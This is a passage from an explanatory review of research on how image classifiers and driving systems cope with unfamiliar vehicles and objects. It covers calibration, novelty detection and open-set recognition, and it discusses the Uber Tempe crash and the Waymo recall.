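People were as accurate on the turned objects as on the upright ones when they had enough time, but with only 40 milliseconds they did about as badly as the vision networks. These people knew what a forklift was, so the result suggests that recognising a turned object takes extra processing as well as knowledge of the category. An ordinary vision network performs a fixed sequence of calculations however difficult the picture is, so a wrong label on an overturned motorcycle doesn't prove that the network learned only a shortcut.

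The choice of pictures was somewhat biased against networks. Ollikka and colleagues selected the pictures with the help of another network, EfficientNet, and nearly half of the turned objects were in poses that EfficientNet had mislabelled. For example, it had labelled the scooter a tricycle. On the turned objects that EfficientNet had labelled correctly, the five vision networks averaged 80 per cent, still well below the score of people with no time limit.

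People with only a glimpse also made different mistakes from the networks. To measure this fairly, the researchers had to allow for agreement by chance. If two viewers are right with probabilities p and q, independently of each other, they are both right or both wrong on a share

c_exp = p · q + (1 − p)(1 − q)

of the pictures. If they actually agree on a share c_obs, their error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

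Two viewers who are each right 70 per cent of the time would, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 58 per cent of the pictures. If this happens on 79 per cent, κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.5. The vision networks' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with people's.

After examining the errors, Ollikka and colleagues suggest that networks rely more on details and people more on overall structure. Networks labelled a rotated stretcher "matchstick", perhaps because its legs look like matches. This is compatible with the shallow-feature reading, but the study can't confirm that reading because it didn't alter details and structure separately.

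The two Gemini models were the exception, with accuracy close to that of people who had unlimited time. They might use the two names to reinterpret the picture, as people can. They might also have trained on more pictures of turned objects, or on the 3D models used in the test, which were available online. Google had published too little about the training data to tell. All the general-purpose models in the test are now old, but Gemini's score shows that AI systems were not bound to do poorly on turned objects, even in 2024.

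### Familiar cars from unfamiliar sides

A network trained on images of one motorcycle only from the front and another only from the side might still recognise the first from the side. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, tested whether networks can do this with cars. They rendered realistic street scenes with five car models, such as the Ford Thunderbird and the Mitsubishi Lancer, and divided the viewing directions between front and side into five ranges, which gave 25 pairings of car and viewpoint.

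They kept five pairings out of training, with each car model and each viewpoint appearing in exactly one of the five. They built several training sets from the other 20 pairings, some covering more pairings than others. Every set had the same number of pictures, so a set with more pairings had fewer pictures of each. The networks started from random parameters and learned to name both the car model and the viewpoint. The car models are types in the sense used here, so the task was narrower than labelling a picture "car".

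Training on more varied pairings made the networks substantially more accurate on pairings missing from the training set, but slightly less accurate on new pictures of pairings they had trained on. An engineer who tested only the familiar pairings would therefore have chosen the less varied training set. The pattern was similar for photographs showing different sides of toy vehicles on a turntable, including buses, cars and tanks.

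Madan and colleagues started with the viewpoints closest to the missing one and added more and more distant ones, and accuracy on the missing pairings still rose. This ruled out the possibility that a more varied training set helps simply because it is more likely to include a viewpoint close to the missing one.

To explain the improvement, they looked at individual neurons near the end of the network. A neuron that helps to recognise a Thunderbird from a new side should respond strongly to Thunderbirds, weakly to other cars, and about equally from every side. They measured the first two properties with a selectivity score S and the third with an invariance score I, after scaling each neuron's activity to lie between 0 and 1:

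S = (a − b) / (a + b)

I = 1 − (highest − lowest activity for the preferred car across viewpoints)

Here a is the neuron's average activity for the car it responds to most, and b is its average for the others. The specialisation score is √(S · I). Two invented neurons show why it needs both parts:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity for the Thunderbird, a | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Average activity for other cars, b | 0.1 | 0 |
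| Thunderbird activity, lowest to highest viewpoint | 0.8 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Selectivity S | 0.8 | 1 |
| Invariance I | 0.8 | 0 |
| Specialisation | 0.8 | 0 |

Neuron B responds only to Thunderbirds seen from one direction, so it doesn't help recognise them from other angles. Other neurons can respond to a particular viewpoint regardless of the car.

Neurons became more specialised as the training pairings became more varied, and accuracy on the pairings left out of training rose too. Specialisation and accuracy were also higher when separate networks learned the car model and the viewpoint than when one network learned both. This is a correlation, since the researchers didn't change the neurons directly to see whether accuracy changed.

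The experiment brings two of the readings closer together. Accuracy depended on the breadth of the training data, as the coverage reading predicts, but the extra pictures did not show the missing pairings. They seem to have taught the networks to separate the car from the direction of view, which is part of learning a category. Madan argues more generally in a doctoral thesis, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that diverse data matters alongside scale and network design because it produces such invariant features. More diverse data doesn't always help, though, since more radar angles didn't help the networks in Shaya's study.

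The new motorcycle is harder in one respect, because it was not in the training images at all, while every car in the missing pairings had appeared there from other sides. Madan and colleagues did test the networks on four new car models, but only on identifying the viewpoint. More varied training improved the networks' performance on that task too.

### German detectors and American cars

Vehicles also differ in size from one country to another. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied detectors for self-driving cars that draw 3D boxes around vehicles in laser scans. KITTI, a standard training dataset, comes from the area around Karlsruhe, Germany. The best-selling car in Germany at the time was the Volkswagen Golf, about four metres long, while the American best-seller was a Ford pickup, about five metres long.

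A detection counted as correct if the predicted box overlapped the true one by more than 70 per cent. Overlap is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. A predicted box that is four metres long instead of five, but otherwise perfect, overlaps by 80 per cent and passes. If its height is also a fifth too small, the overlap falls to 64 per cent and it fails.

The table gives average precision for nearby and clearly visible cars, a score out of 100 that is higher when the detector finds more cars and raises fewer false alarms. The last column shows the score after the researchers corrected the size of each detected car's box without moving or turning it.

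| Where the test data come from | Trained on local data | Trained in Germany | Trained in Germany, true sizes supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami and Pittsburgh | 57.8 | 27.7 | 65.7 |
| Boston and Singapore | 38.1 | 13.3 | 33.5 |
| Palo Alto | 87.3 | 51.8 | 74.8 |
| Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco | 85.3 | 11.9 | 77.1 |

Wrong box sizes explain most of the drop in performance. In the reverse direction, detectors trained on the other collections drew boxes that were too big for German cars. When Wang and colleagues relaxed the overlap requirement to below 40 per cent, these detectors did about as well in Germany as the one trained there, so they were finding the cars but drawing boxes sized for the cars in their training data.

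The researchers' correction needs only the average height, width and length of cars in each place, which vehicle registration offices or sales websites could supply. It resizes the cars in the original training scenes by the difference between the two sets of averages, then trains the detector a little more on the altered scenes. In the last row of the table, this raised the score from 11.9 to 53.3. Adding the difference directly to the predicted boxes was less reliable, and on the Miami and Pittsburgh data it lowered the score from 27.7 to 9.0. The detectors had already partly adjusted their boxes to the new cars, so adding the full difference overcorrected.

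This result favours the category reading, at least for telling cars from everything else in a street. Detectors trained in one country could still find cars in another, but what they had learned about car size mostly didn't carry over. However, the experiment considered only one category, "car", so the detectors never had to separate a large pickup from a truck. They also worked from laser scans, so they couldn't use colour or photographic texture as shortcuts. A correct label on a new motorcycle doesn't guarantee correct answers to other questions about it. For example, a self-driving car could recognise an unusually long motorcycle and still misjudge how much room the motorcycle needs.

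### When a part is different

People would notice that a motorcycle had two front wheels instead of one. Researchers have studied changes like this mainly in vision-language models, by asking the models to count the parts.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by giving a dog a fifth leg or an Adidas shoe a fourth stripe. They also altered the logos of three car brands, changing features such as prongs or circles, and placed the logos on vehicles. People checked the pictures and rejected unclear ones. The researchers then asked five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, neutral questions such as how many legs an animal has.

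All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. They averaged 17 per cent accuracy on the altered ones, with 0.4 per cent on the car logos and 2.5 per cent on mammals with an extra leg. About three-quarters of all answers matched the usual version of the object, so poor counting alone can't explain the errors.

Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points. Writing the subject's name in the picture, such as "Adidas", lowered it by 2 to 6 points. Both results suggest that the more clearly a picture shows a familiar object, the more the model's answer depends on what it learned about that object in training.

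Newer models have replaced those five, but the pattern persists. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on pairs of ordinary and altered pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. The models averaged 91.6 per cent accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9 and 97.5 per cent. Most of the models' wrong answers were the usual number.

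Alzahrani and colleagues also found that the models' internal numbers partly contained the evidence needed for the right answer. When a model answered with the usual count, it had given less weight to the parts in question. Increasing that weight reduced the errors, as did prompting the model to reason.

None of this directly favours any of the three readings, because the models had to count parts rather than name a category. If they behave the same way with vehicles, a model could correctly label a three-wheeled motorcycle "motorcycle" and then report that it has two wheels, missing the feature that makes it unusual.

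That could be harmless or even useful when the altered part doesn't affect the category, but it would cause errors when the part does. If someone removed the engine and tank from a picture of a light motorcycle and added pedals, people would start to call it a bicycle, but a model that depended on overall resemblance might still label it "motorcycle". To test this, researchers could make the change one part at a time, have people label each picture, and check whether the model's label changes at the same point as theirs.

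## Whether a classifier can tell that a vehicle is unfamiliar

A network that labels a bicycle "motorcycle" with low confidence does little harm, because a traffic system can send doubtful photographs to a person, but nobody will check the label if the confidence is 98 per cent. Robustness to novelty may therefore require a classifier both to label an unfamiliar vehicle correctly and to signal that it is unfamiliar. Armstrong likewise argues that AI systems should recognise situations unlike their training.

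The classifier should label a new motorcycle "motorcycle", with a confidence that matches how often it is right about such machines, but it should decline to label a jet ski. A separate warning that the type is new would help even when the label is correct, because engineers would then know which vehicles to add to the training data.

### Expected calibration error

A classifier is well calibrated if it is right about 80 per cent of the time when its confidence is about 80 per cent. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the test photographs into bins by confidence, find the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the differences:

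ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n is the number of photographs and n_b is the number in bin b. The other two terms are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose a classifier labels 200 photographs of new vehicles, with these invented results:

| Confidence | Photographs | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 100 | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
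| 80–90% | 60 | 85% | 80% | 5 points |
| 50–60% | 40 | 55% | 60% | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 25 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 15 points. Overall, the classifier is right 71 per cent of the time and its average confidence is 84 per cent, a difference of 13 points. The ECE is larger because underconfidence in the lowest bin adds to the total instead of offsetting overconfidence in the other two.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful. If this classifier gave every label a confidence of 71 per cent, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use the confidence to tell which labels were wrong. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one.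 An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. For novelty detection, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one.

### Confidence on unseen types

In August 2026, Su and colleagues published a study of calibration on unseen types. They used two tasks from BREEDS, Living-17 and Non-living-26, and three other datasets. ImageNet-25 has the 25 broad categories that Hendrycks and Dietterich chose, with 383 types for training and 3,872 unseen ones. The iNaturalist dataset has 25 biological orders, and half of the species in each were held out. The third dataset, CIFAR-100, consists of tiny images.

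The team trained up to five architectures on each dataset, starting from random parameters and using only the category labels, as in BREEDS. They then calculated three gaps for each network:

- accuracy gap = accuracy on seen types − accuracy on unseen types
- confidence gap = average confidence on seen types − average confidence on unseen types
- calibration gap = ECE on unseen types − ECE on seen types

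If confidence fell as much as accuracy, the network would be about as well calibrated on unseen types as on seen ones. These are the results for ResNet-50, with the figure for seen types first:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0% → 60.7% | 93.4% → 82.3% | 2.5 → 21.7 |
| Living-17 | 89.2% → 56.8% | 93.4% → 84.4% | 4.5 → 27.6 |
| Non-living-26 | 84.0% → 45.3% | 88.1% → 71.8% | 4.4 → 26.5 |
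| iNaturalist | 76.2% → 63.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 10.3 → 19.3 |

On man-made objects, which include the cars, buses and trucks, accuracy fell by about 39 points but confidence fell by only 16. On the unseen types, the network was wrong more than half the time, but its average confidence was 72 per cent. Every network on every dataset showed the same pattern, with calibration gaps of 5 to 28 points. Newer designs didn't help much, and on the three datasets drawn from ImageNet, the two most modern architectures both had larger calibration gaps than ResNet-50.

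Confidence was also worse at separating correct from incorrect answers on unseen types, with an AUROC on Non-living-26 of 0.76, down from 0.92 on seen types. A traffic system that sent its least confident labels to a person would still catch some of the mistakes on new vehicles, but it would miss many more than it did in tests on familiar vehicles.

To check whether confidence always lags behind accuracy when a task gets harder, Su and colleagues damaged photographs of the seen types with blur, noise and other corruptions until ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it had on the unseen types. Its confidence fell considerably more on the damaged photographs, by 23.1 points on Non-living-26 compared with 16.2 for the unseen types. Averaged over four datasets, the drops were 17.3 and 9.9 points.

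A blurred photograph of a familiar truck lowers a classifier's confidence more than a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar one, even when the risk of error is the same. This may be because blur weakens the evidence for every category, while a sharp picture of a forklift shows clear edges, wheels and bodywork that can strongly suggest the wrong category.

### Correcting the confidence afterwards

Engineers often correct calibration without retraining the network. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides every category score by a number T before softmax, as CLIP does with its similarities. With scores of 3 for motorcycle, 1 for bicycle and 0 for car, a T of 2 lowers the confidence in "motorcycle" from 84 to 63 per cent. The label stays the same because dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change their order. Engineers choose T so that confidence matches accuracy on a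 set of labelled photographs.

Su and colleagues chose T using held-out photographs of seen types, as an engineer without pictures of next year's vehicles would have to. On Non-living-26, temperature scaling lowered the ECE on seen types from 4.4 to 1.6 points, but on unseen types only from 26.5 to 18.7. It worked best on iNaturalist, where the ECE on unseen types fell from 19.3 to 8.3. A more flexible method, which adjusts each category separately, did worse than temperature scaling on unseen types in three of the four datasets.

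The researchers also chose T using the unseen types, which is impossible in practice but shows what the method could achieve. The ECE on unseen types then fell to between 2 and 5 points, but the same T made the network underconfident on familiar types and raised their ECE to about 10. An engineer would need one temperature for familiar vehicles and another for new ones, and so would have to know which vehicles were new.

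### Scores meant to detect novelty

Su and colleagues tested three standard scores that might indicate whether a vehicle is unfamiliar. The simplest is the classifier's confidence, where a low value is treated as a sign of novelty. The energy score uses the raw category scores, including their overall size, which softmax discards. For example, softmax gives the same probabilities for scores of 3, 1 and 0 as for scores of 13, 11 and 10. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a picture's internal features lie from the average features of the nearest training category.

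| Dataset | Confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Living-17 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Non-living-26 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| iNaturalist | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

The numbers are AUROCs for ResNet-50, where 0.5 is chance. An AUROC of 0.74 is too low to be much use. When the confidence threshold was set to wrongly flag 5 per cent of familiar types as unfamiliar, it flagged only 12 to 16 per cent of the unseen types on the three datasets from ImageNet, and 6 per cent on iNaturalist.

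Some of that weak signal might come from errors rather than novelty, because a network is wrong more often on unseen types and tends to be less confident when it is wrong. To check, the researchers repeated the test using only correctly labelled pictures, and the AUROCs fell by at most 0.04. A new motorcycle that the network labels correctly would therefore tend to get slightly lower confidence than a familiar one, but the difference would usually be too small to notice.

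The Mahalanobis distance did slightly worse than chance. Su and colleagues think that training on category labels alone makes the network's internal features similar for all types within a category, so that a new type also ends up close to the familiar ones. If so, the similarity that helps the network label a new motorcycle correctly also makes it hard to tell that the motorcycle is new.

### More types in training, and narrower labels

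Calibration on unseen types remained good for some ImageNet-25 categories. The training data for "wheeled vehicle" covered 27 types, and accuracy fell only from 95.7 per cent on those to 90.0 per cent on unseen types, while expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 3.1 to 5.1. "Dog", with 117 training types, did even better. "Big cat" had only three, and its accuracy fell from 96.0 to 5.3 per cent while its ECE rose from 2.1 to 80.6. The categories also included "cat", an easy wrong answer for an unseen big cat. Across all 25 categories, those with fewer training types tended to show more overconfidence on unseen types (rank correlation −0.82).

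A controlled experiment supports the idea that the number of types matters. Su and colleagues increased the number of training types per category from one to four while keeping the number of pictures constant. The calibration gap shrank from 30.6 to 22.6 points, and accuracy on unseen types rose from 26.1 to 45.8 per cent. This fits the coverage reading, since both measures improved with more variety and no extra pictures.

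The result for wheeled vehicles is encouraging for the new motorcycle, but the test was easy. The other 24 categories were things like fruit, footwear and fish, so there was no other vehicle category to confuse an unfamiliar vehicle with. The network did much worse in Non-living-26, where it had to separate cars, buses and trucks after training on two types of each.

Pretraining helped too. When the team started with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's thousand narrow labels and trained only a new last layer on the 25 categories, the calibration gap fell from 19.2 to 12.8 points. The accuracy gap hardly changed, so the improvement came mostly from lower confidence on unseen types. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.45 to 0.75. A network that has learned to tell a moped from a motor scooter must have distinct internal representations for different types, which probably makes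 a new type easier to detect.

Su and colleagues didn't test web-scale models. They cite earlier work in which large pretrained models were better calibrated under other distribution shifts, and their own pretraining result is consistent with that work. But neither shows how confident a CLIP model would be about an unseen type of vehicle.

### Recognising that a car model is new

A classifier whose labels are car models has no correct label for an unseen model. Naming the known models while rejecting unknown ones is called open-set recognition. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) built a test for it from Stanford Cars, a collection with 196 labels such as "Aston Martin V8 Vantage Convertible 2012". They trained networks on 98 of the labels and held out the other 98.

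Vaze and colleagues sorted the held-out cars by how much of the name they shared with a training car. The 76 "easy" cars shared only the make, while the 22 "hard" cars shared the make and model and differed only in body style or year. The hard group is about as close as any experiment comes to next year's version of an existing motorcycle, though Vaze and colleagues warn that cars with similar names don't always look similar. They pretrained their networks on pictures of places instead of the usual ImageNet, because ImageNet includes some of the same kinds of object.

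Vaze and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier with good training did about as well as a leading specialised method. The classifier labelled 97.1 per cent of the known cars correctly. They used its largest raw category score to decide whether a car was known. On a combined measure of naming known cars and rejecting unknown ones, the classifier scored 92.2 out of 100 with the easy group and 81.1 with the hard group, while the specialised method scored 92.8 and 82.3.

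Across several small datasets, more accurate classifiers were also better at rejecting unknown classes, with a correlation of 0.95. The correlation was weaker among different architectures on ImageNet (0.88 for hard unknown classes and 0.63 for easy ones). General progress in image classification has therefore probably improved novelty detection.

*SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent results on the same split of car models. Its plain classifier separated known from unknown cars with an AUROC of 0.88 for the easy group and 0.80 for the hard one, while the best results from specialised methods were 0.91 and 0.82. Subtle changes between model years are evidently still difficult to detect. These networks were less accurate on known cars than the one Vaze and colleagues used, with the best reaching about 93 per cent, so higher AUROCs may be achievable.

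Novelty scores also don't always rise as pictures get stranger. Vaze and colleagues trained a network on the small photographs of CIFAR-100 and found that it was worse at detecting random noise (an AUROC of 0.74) than photographs from a similar collection (0.78), though a person would find the noise far easier to reject.

### New type, familiar category

Whether a new motorcycle should count as novel depends on what the labels mean. Vaze and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier trained on Labradors and British Shorthair cats. A poodle belongs to an unknown class if the labels stand for breeds, but to a known class if they stand for dogs and cats. Two training examples aren't enough to tell which meaning is intended.

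A traffic authority may want to know both that a vehicle is a motorcycle and that its type is new. A classifier trained to identify individual vehicle models could in principle show both. Suppose it gives a new vehicle probabilities of 30, 28 and 22 per cent for three motorcycle models, and divides the remaining 20 per cent among bicycles and cars. The total probability of a motorcycle is 80 per cent, but no single model gets more than 30 per cent, which could be a sign that the type is new. A classifier with only the labels "motorcycle", "bicycle" and "car" would give only the total probability of a motorcycle.

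Narrow labels helped in the pretraining experiment, which suggests that this design is worth trying. It might not always work, because in the car experiments, networks with narrow labels still often gave a car from an unseen year the label of a nearly identical car with high confidence. That mistake would be harmless in a system that only needs the category.

### Unfamiliar pictures and wrong labels

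Operators often use a novelty detector as a proxy for whether a label is wrong. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested how good this proxy is on radar images of military vehicles. They trained networks to recognise ten vehicles from simulated images with heavy noise added. The detector measured how far the network's internal features for each test image were from those of the nearest training-like example. Its threshold was meant to flag about 1 per cent of images similar to the training data.

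The table shows two of the networks, which differed only in their random starting parameters. The vehicles were familiar in every row, and only the images changed.

| Test images | Network A: flagged | Network A: correct | Network D: flagged | Network D: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1.6% | 95.7% | 1.6% | 96.1% |
| Simulated, without noise | 66.2% | 98.4% | 90.6% | 93.5% |
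| Real radar, similar angle | 30.2% | 69.0% | 32.1% | 87.2% |
| Real radar, steeper angle | 87.7% | 26.3% | 95.6% | 80.7% |

The detector flagged two-thirds of the noise-free images for network A, which labelled almost all of them correctly. It flagged fewer than a third of the real images at a similar angle, where network A made far more mistakes. On the steeper images, of which there were only 114, the detector flagged more for network D than for network A, yet D was three times as accurate. Rainey and colleagues conclude that whether an image is flagged as out-of-distribution is a poor proxy for whether it is mislabelled.

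Within a set, the detector's flags gave some indication of which labels were wrong. Among the real images at a similar angle, network A correctly labelled 76 per cent of those the detector passed and 52 per cent of those it flagged. An operator could reasonably use such a detector to choose which pictures to check first, but not to estimate how many labels are wrong.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares ten methods for estimating how many errors a classifier makes on new data without checking any of that data's labels. It tests them on 29 datasets that differ from the training data. One of the simplest methods sets a confidence threshold on familiar data so that the share of pictures above it equals the classifier's accuracy on that data. The predicted accuracy on new pictures is then the share of them above the same threshold.

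For each dataset, Yu and colleagues checked how well each method ranked the networks by their true accuracy. Many methods did very well on artificially damaged photographs, and the threshold method reached a rank correlation of 0.93 on ImageNet-C. On two collections of wildlife pictures from different camera sites, none of the ten methods reached 0.7.

They did worst on datasets with a strong shortcut. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, most of the blond people in the training data are women, and networks confidently label blond men as not blond. A method that relies on confidence can't detect these mistakes. A vehicle classifier that had learned to recognise riders' helmets could be as confident about a bicycle with a helmeted rider as about a motorcycle. A city that wants to know how well its classifier handles this year's vehicles will probably have to pay people to label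 images of some of them.

### A roadside classifier that can answer "unknown"

*An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (Padmanaban and Feng, 2026) describes a system that counts which kinds of vehicle overtake cyclists. A detector finds each vehicle and labels it car, truck, bus or motorcycle. A second network sorts the cars and trucks into six body types. When its confidence is below a threshold of 60 per cent, the system outputs "unknown".

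The researchers tested it on 3,805 overtaking vehicles filmed on a street in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and then on 311 filmed from a research bicycle at other sites. Accuracy fell from 94 to 89 per cent, counting every "unknown" as an error. The second network's training data included pictures from the Ann Arbor street, so the first figure may be too high. The places and the camera position were new in the second test, but the vehicles were ordinary types.

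| | Ann Arbor street | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Minivans labelled correctly | 115 of 126 (91%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Minivans labelled "unknown" | 3 (2.4%) | 4 (25.0%) |
| Minivans given a wrong label | 8 (6.3%) | 3 (18.8%) |
| Cars labelled correctly | 1,284 of 1,416 (91%) | 107 of 126 (85%) |
| Cars labelled "unknown" | 78 (5.5%) | 9 (7.1%) |
| Cars given a wrong label | 54 (3.8%) | 10 (7.9%) |

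Padmanaban and Feng cite the minivans as evidence that the threshold works, because the network answered "unknown" about ten times as often when it had trouble. That is better than labelling all the difficult minivans wrongly. But the increase is based on only four minivans, compared with three vehicles in a much larger sample, and the rate of wrong labels on minivans also tripled.

Ordinary cars give a larger sample and a less favourable result. The share with wrong labels doubled at the new sites, where the classifier labelled all ten of the misidentified cars as SUVs. The share labelled "unknown" rose by less than two percentage points. The classifier therefore failed to flag most of the extra errors on cars, much as in the experiments on unseen types.

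A new motorcycle that the detector labeled correctly would never reach this threshold, because the system keeps the detector's label for motorcycles instead of sending them to the second network. If the detector labeled an enclosed motorcycle as a car, the second network would have to choose among six body types, none of them correct. The system would then output "unknown" only if its confidence was low.

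### What a driving system does with an unknown object

"Unknown" is a safe answer in a count of passing vehicles, but in a self-driving car its safety depends on what the car does next. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Smart Cities Dive, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but identified a collision as imminent only 1.2 seconds before. In between, the software kept changing its label for her among vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, as Streetsblog USA (2019) reported from the official investigation.

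According to the investigation by the NTSB, the American agency that examines transport accidents, the changing labels mattered because the system used an object's label to predict its path. The system combined laser, radar and camera data to detect an object, measure its speed and direction, and label it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of objects with that label. For example, it would normally predict that a vehicle in a lane would keep going along the lane.

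Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the object's past positions. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as standing still and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. This made "other" one of the most dangerous labels for a person walking towards that path, even though it best reflected the system's uncertainty about what it had detected.

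The label "pedestrian" would not have been enough by itself either. The system assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing, and it could predict that one would cross only if the label stayed the same long enough for the system to use the measured speed. Accuracy on single photographs doesn't measure this stability, since a classifier that is right nine times in ten could still change its label repeatedly during an approach.

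A system can avoid an object without naming it if it keeps the measurements separate from the label. Suppose the laser scanner detects something 6 metres to the left of the car's path, and one second later the object is 4.5 metres from it. At that speed the object will reach the path in three more seconds, whether it is a pedestrian, a bicycle or a machine nobody has seen before. If the system discards the first position and assumes the object is stationary, it predicts that the object will never reach the path.

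The NTSB reports that after the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed. Uber told investigators that the revised system would have started to brake more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). The classifier was only one of several failures. The safety driver was watching a video on a phone, and the system was designed to hold back braking for one second after detecting an emergency.

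In December 2023, two Waymo self-driving cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (Shepardson, 2024) reports that a tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle while driving straight along a lane meant for turning. Nobody was hurt. Waymo updated its software and, in February 2024, recalled 444 vehicles.

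In the explanation quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Self-driving taxi company recalls software after crashes in Phoenix*, Waymo said that the mismatch between the directions of the two trucks led the car to predict the pickup's movement wrongly. It didn't mention a wrong category. Both trucks were ordinary, and "pickup truck" would have been a correct label for the one that the cars hit. The arrangement of the trucks was unfamiliar, but a novelty detector given a cropped picture of the pickup could easily miss that. The pickup's movement offered a more direct warning, because its measured path would have departed from the predicted one whatever its label.
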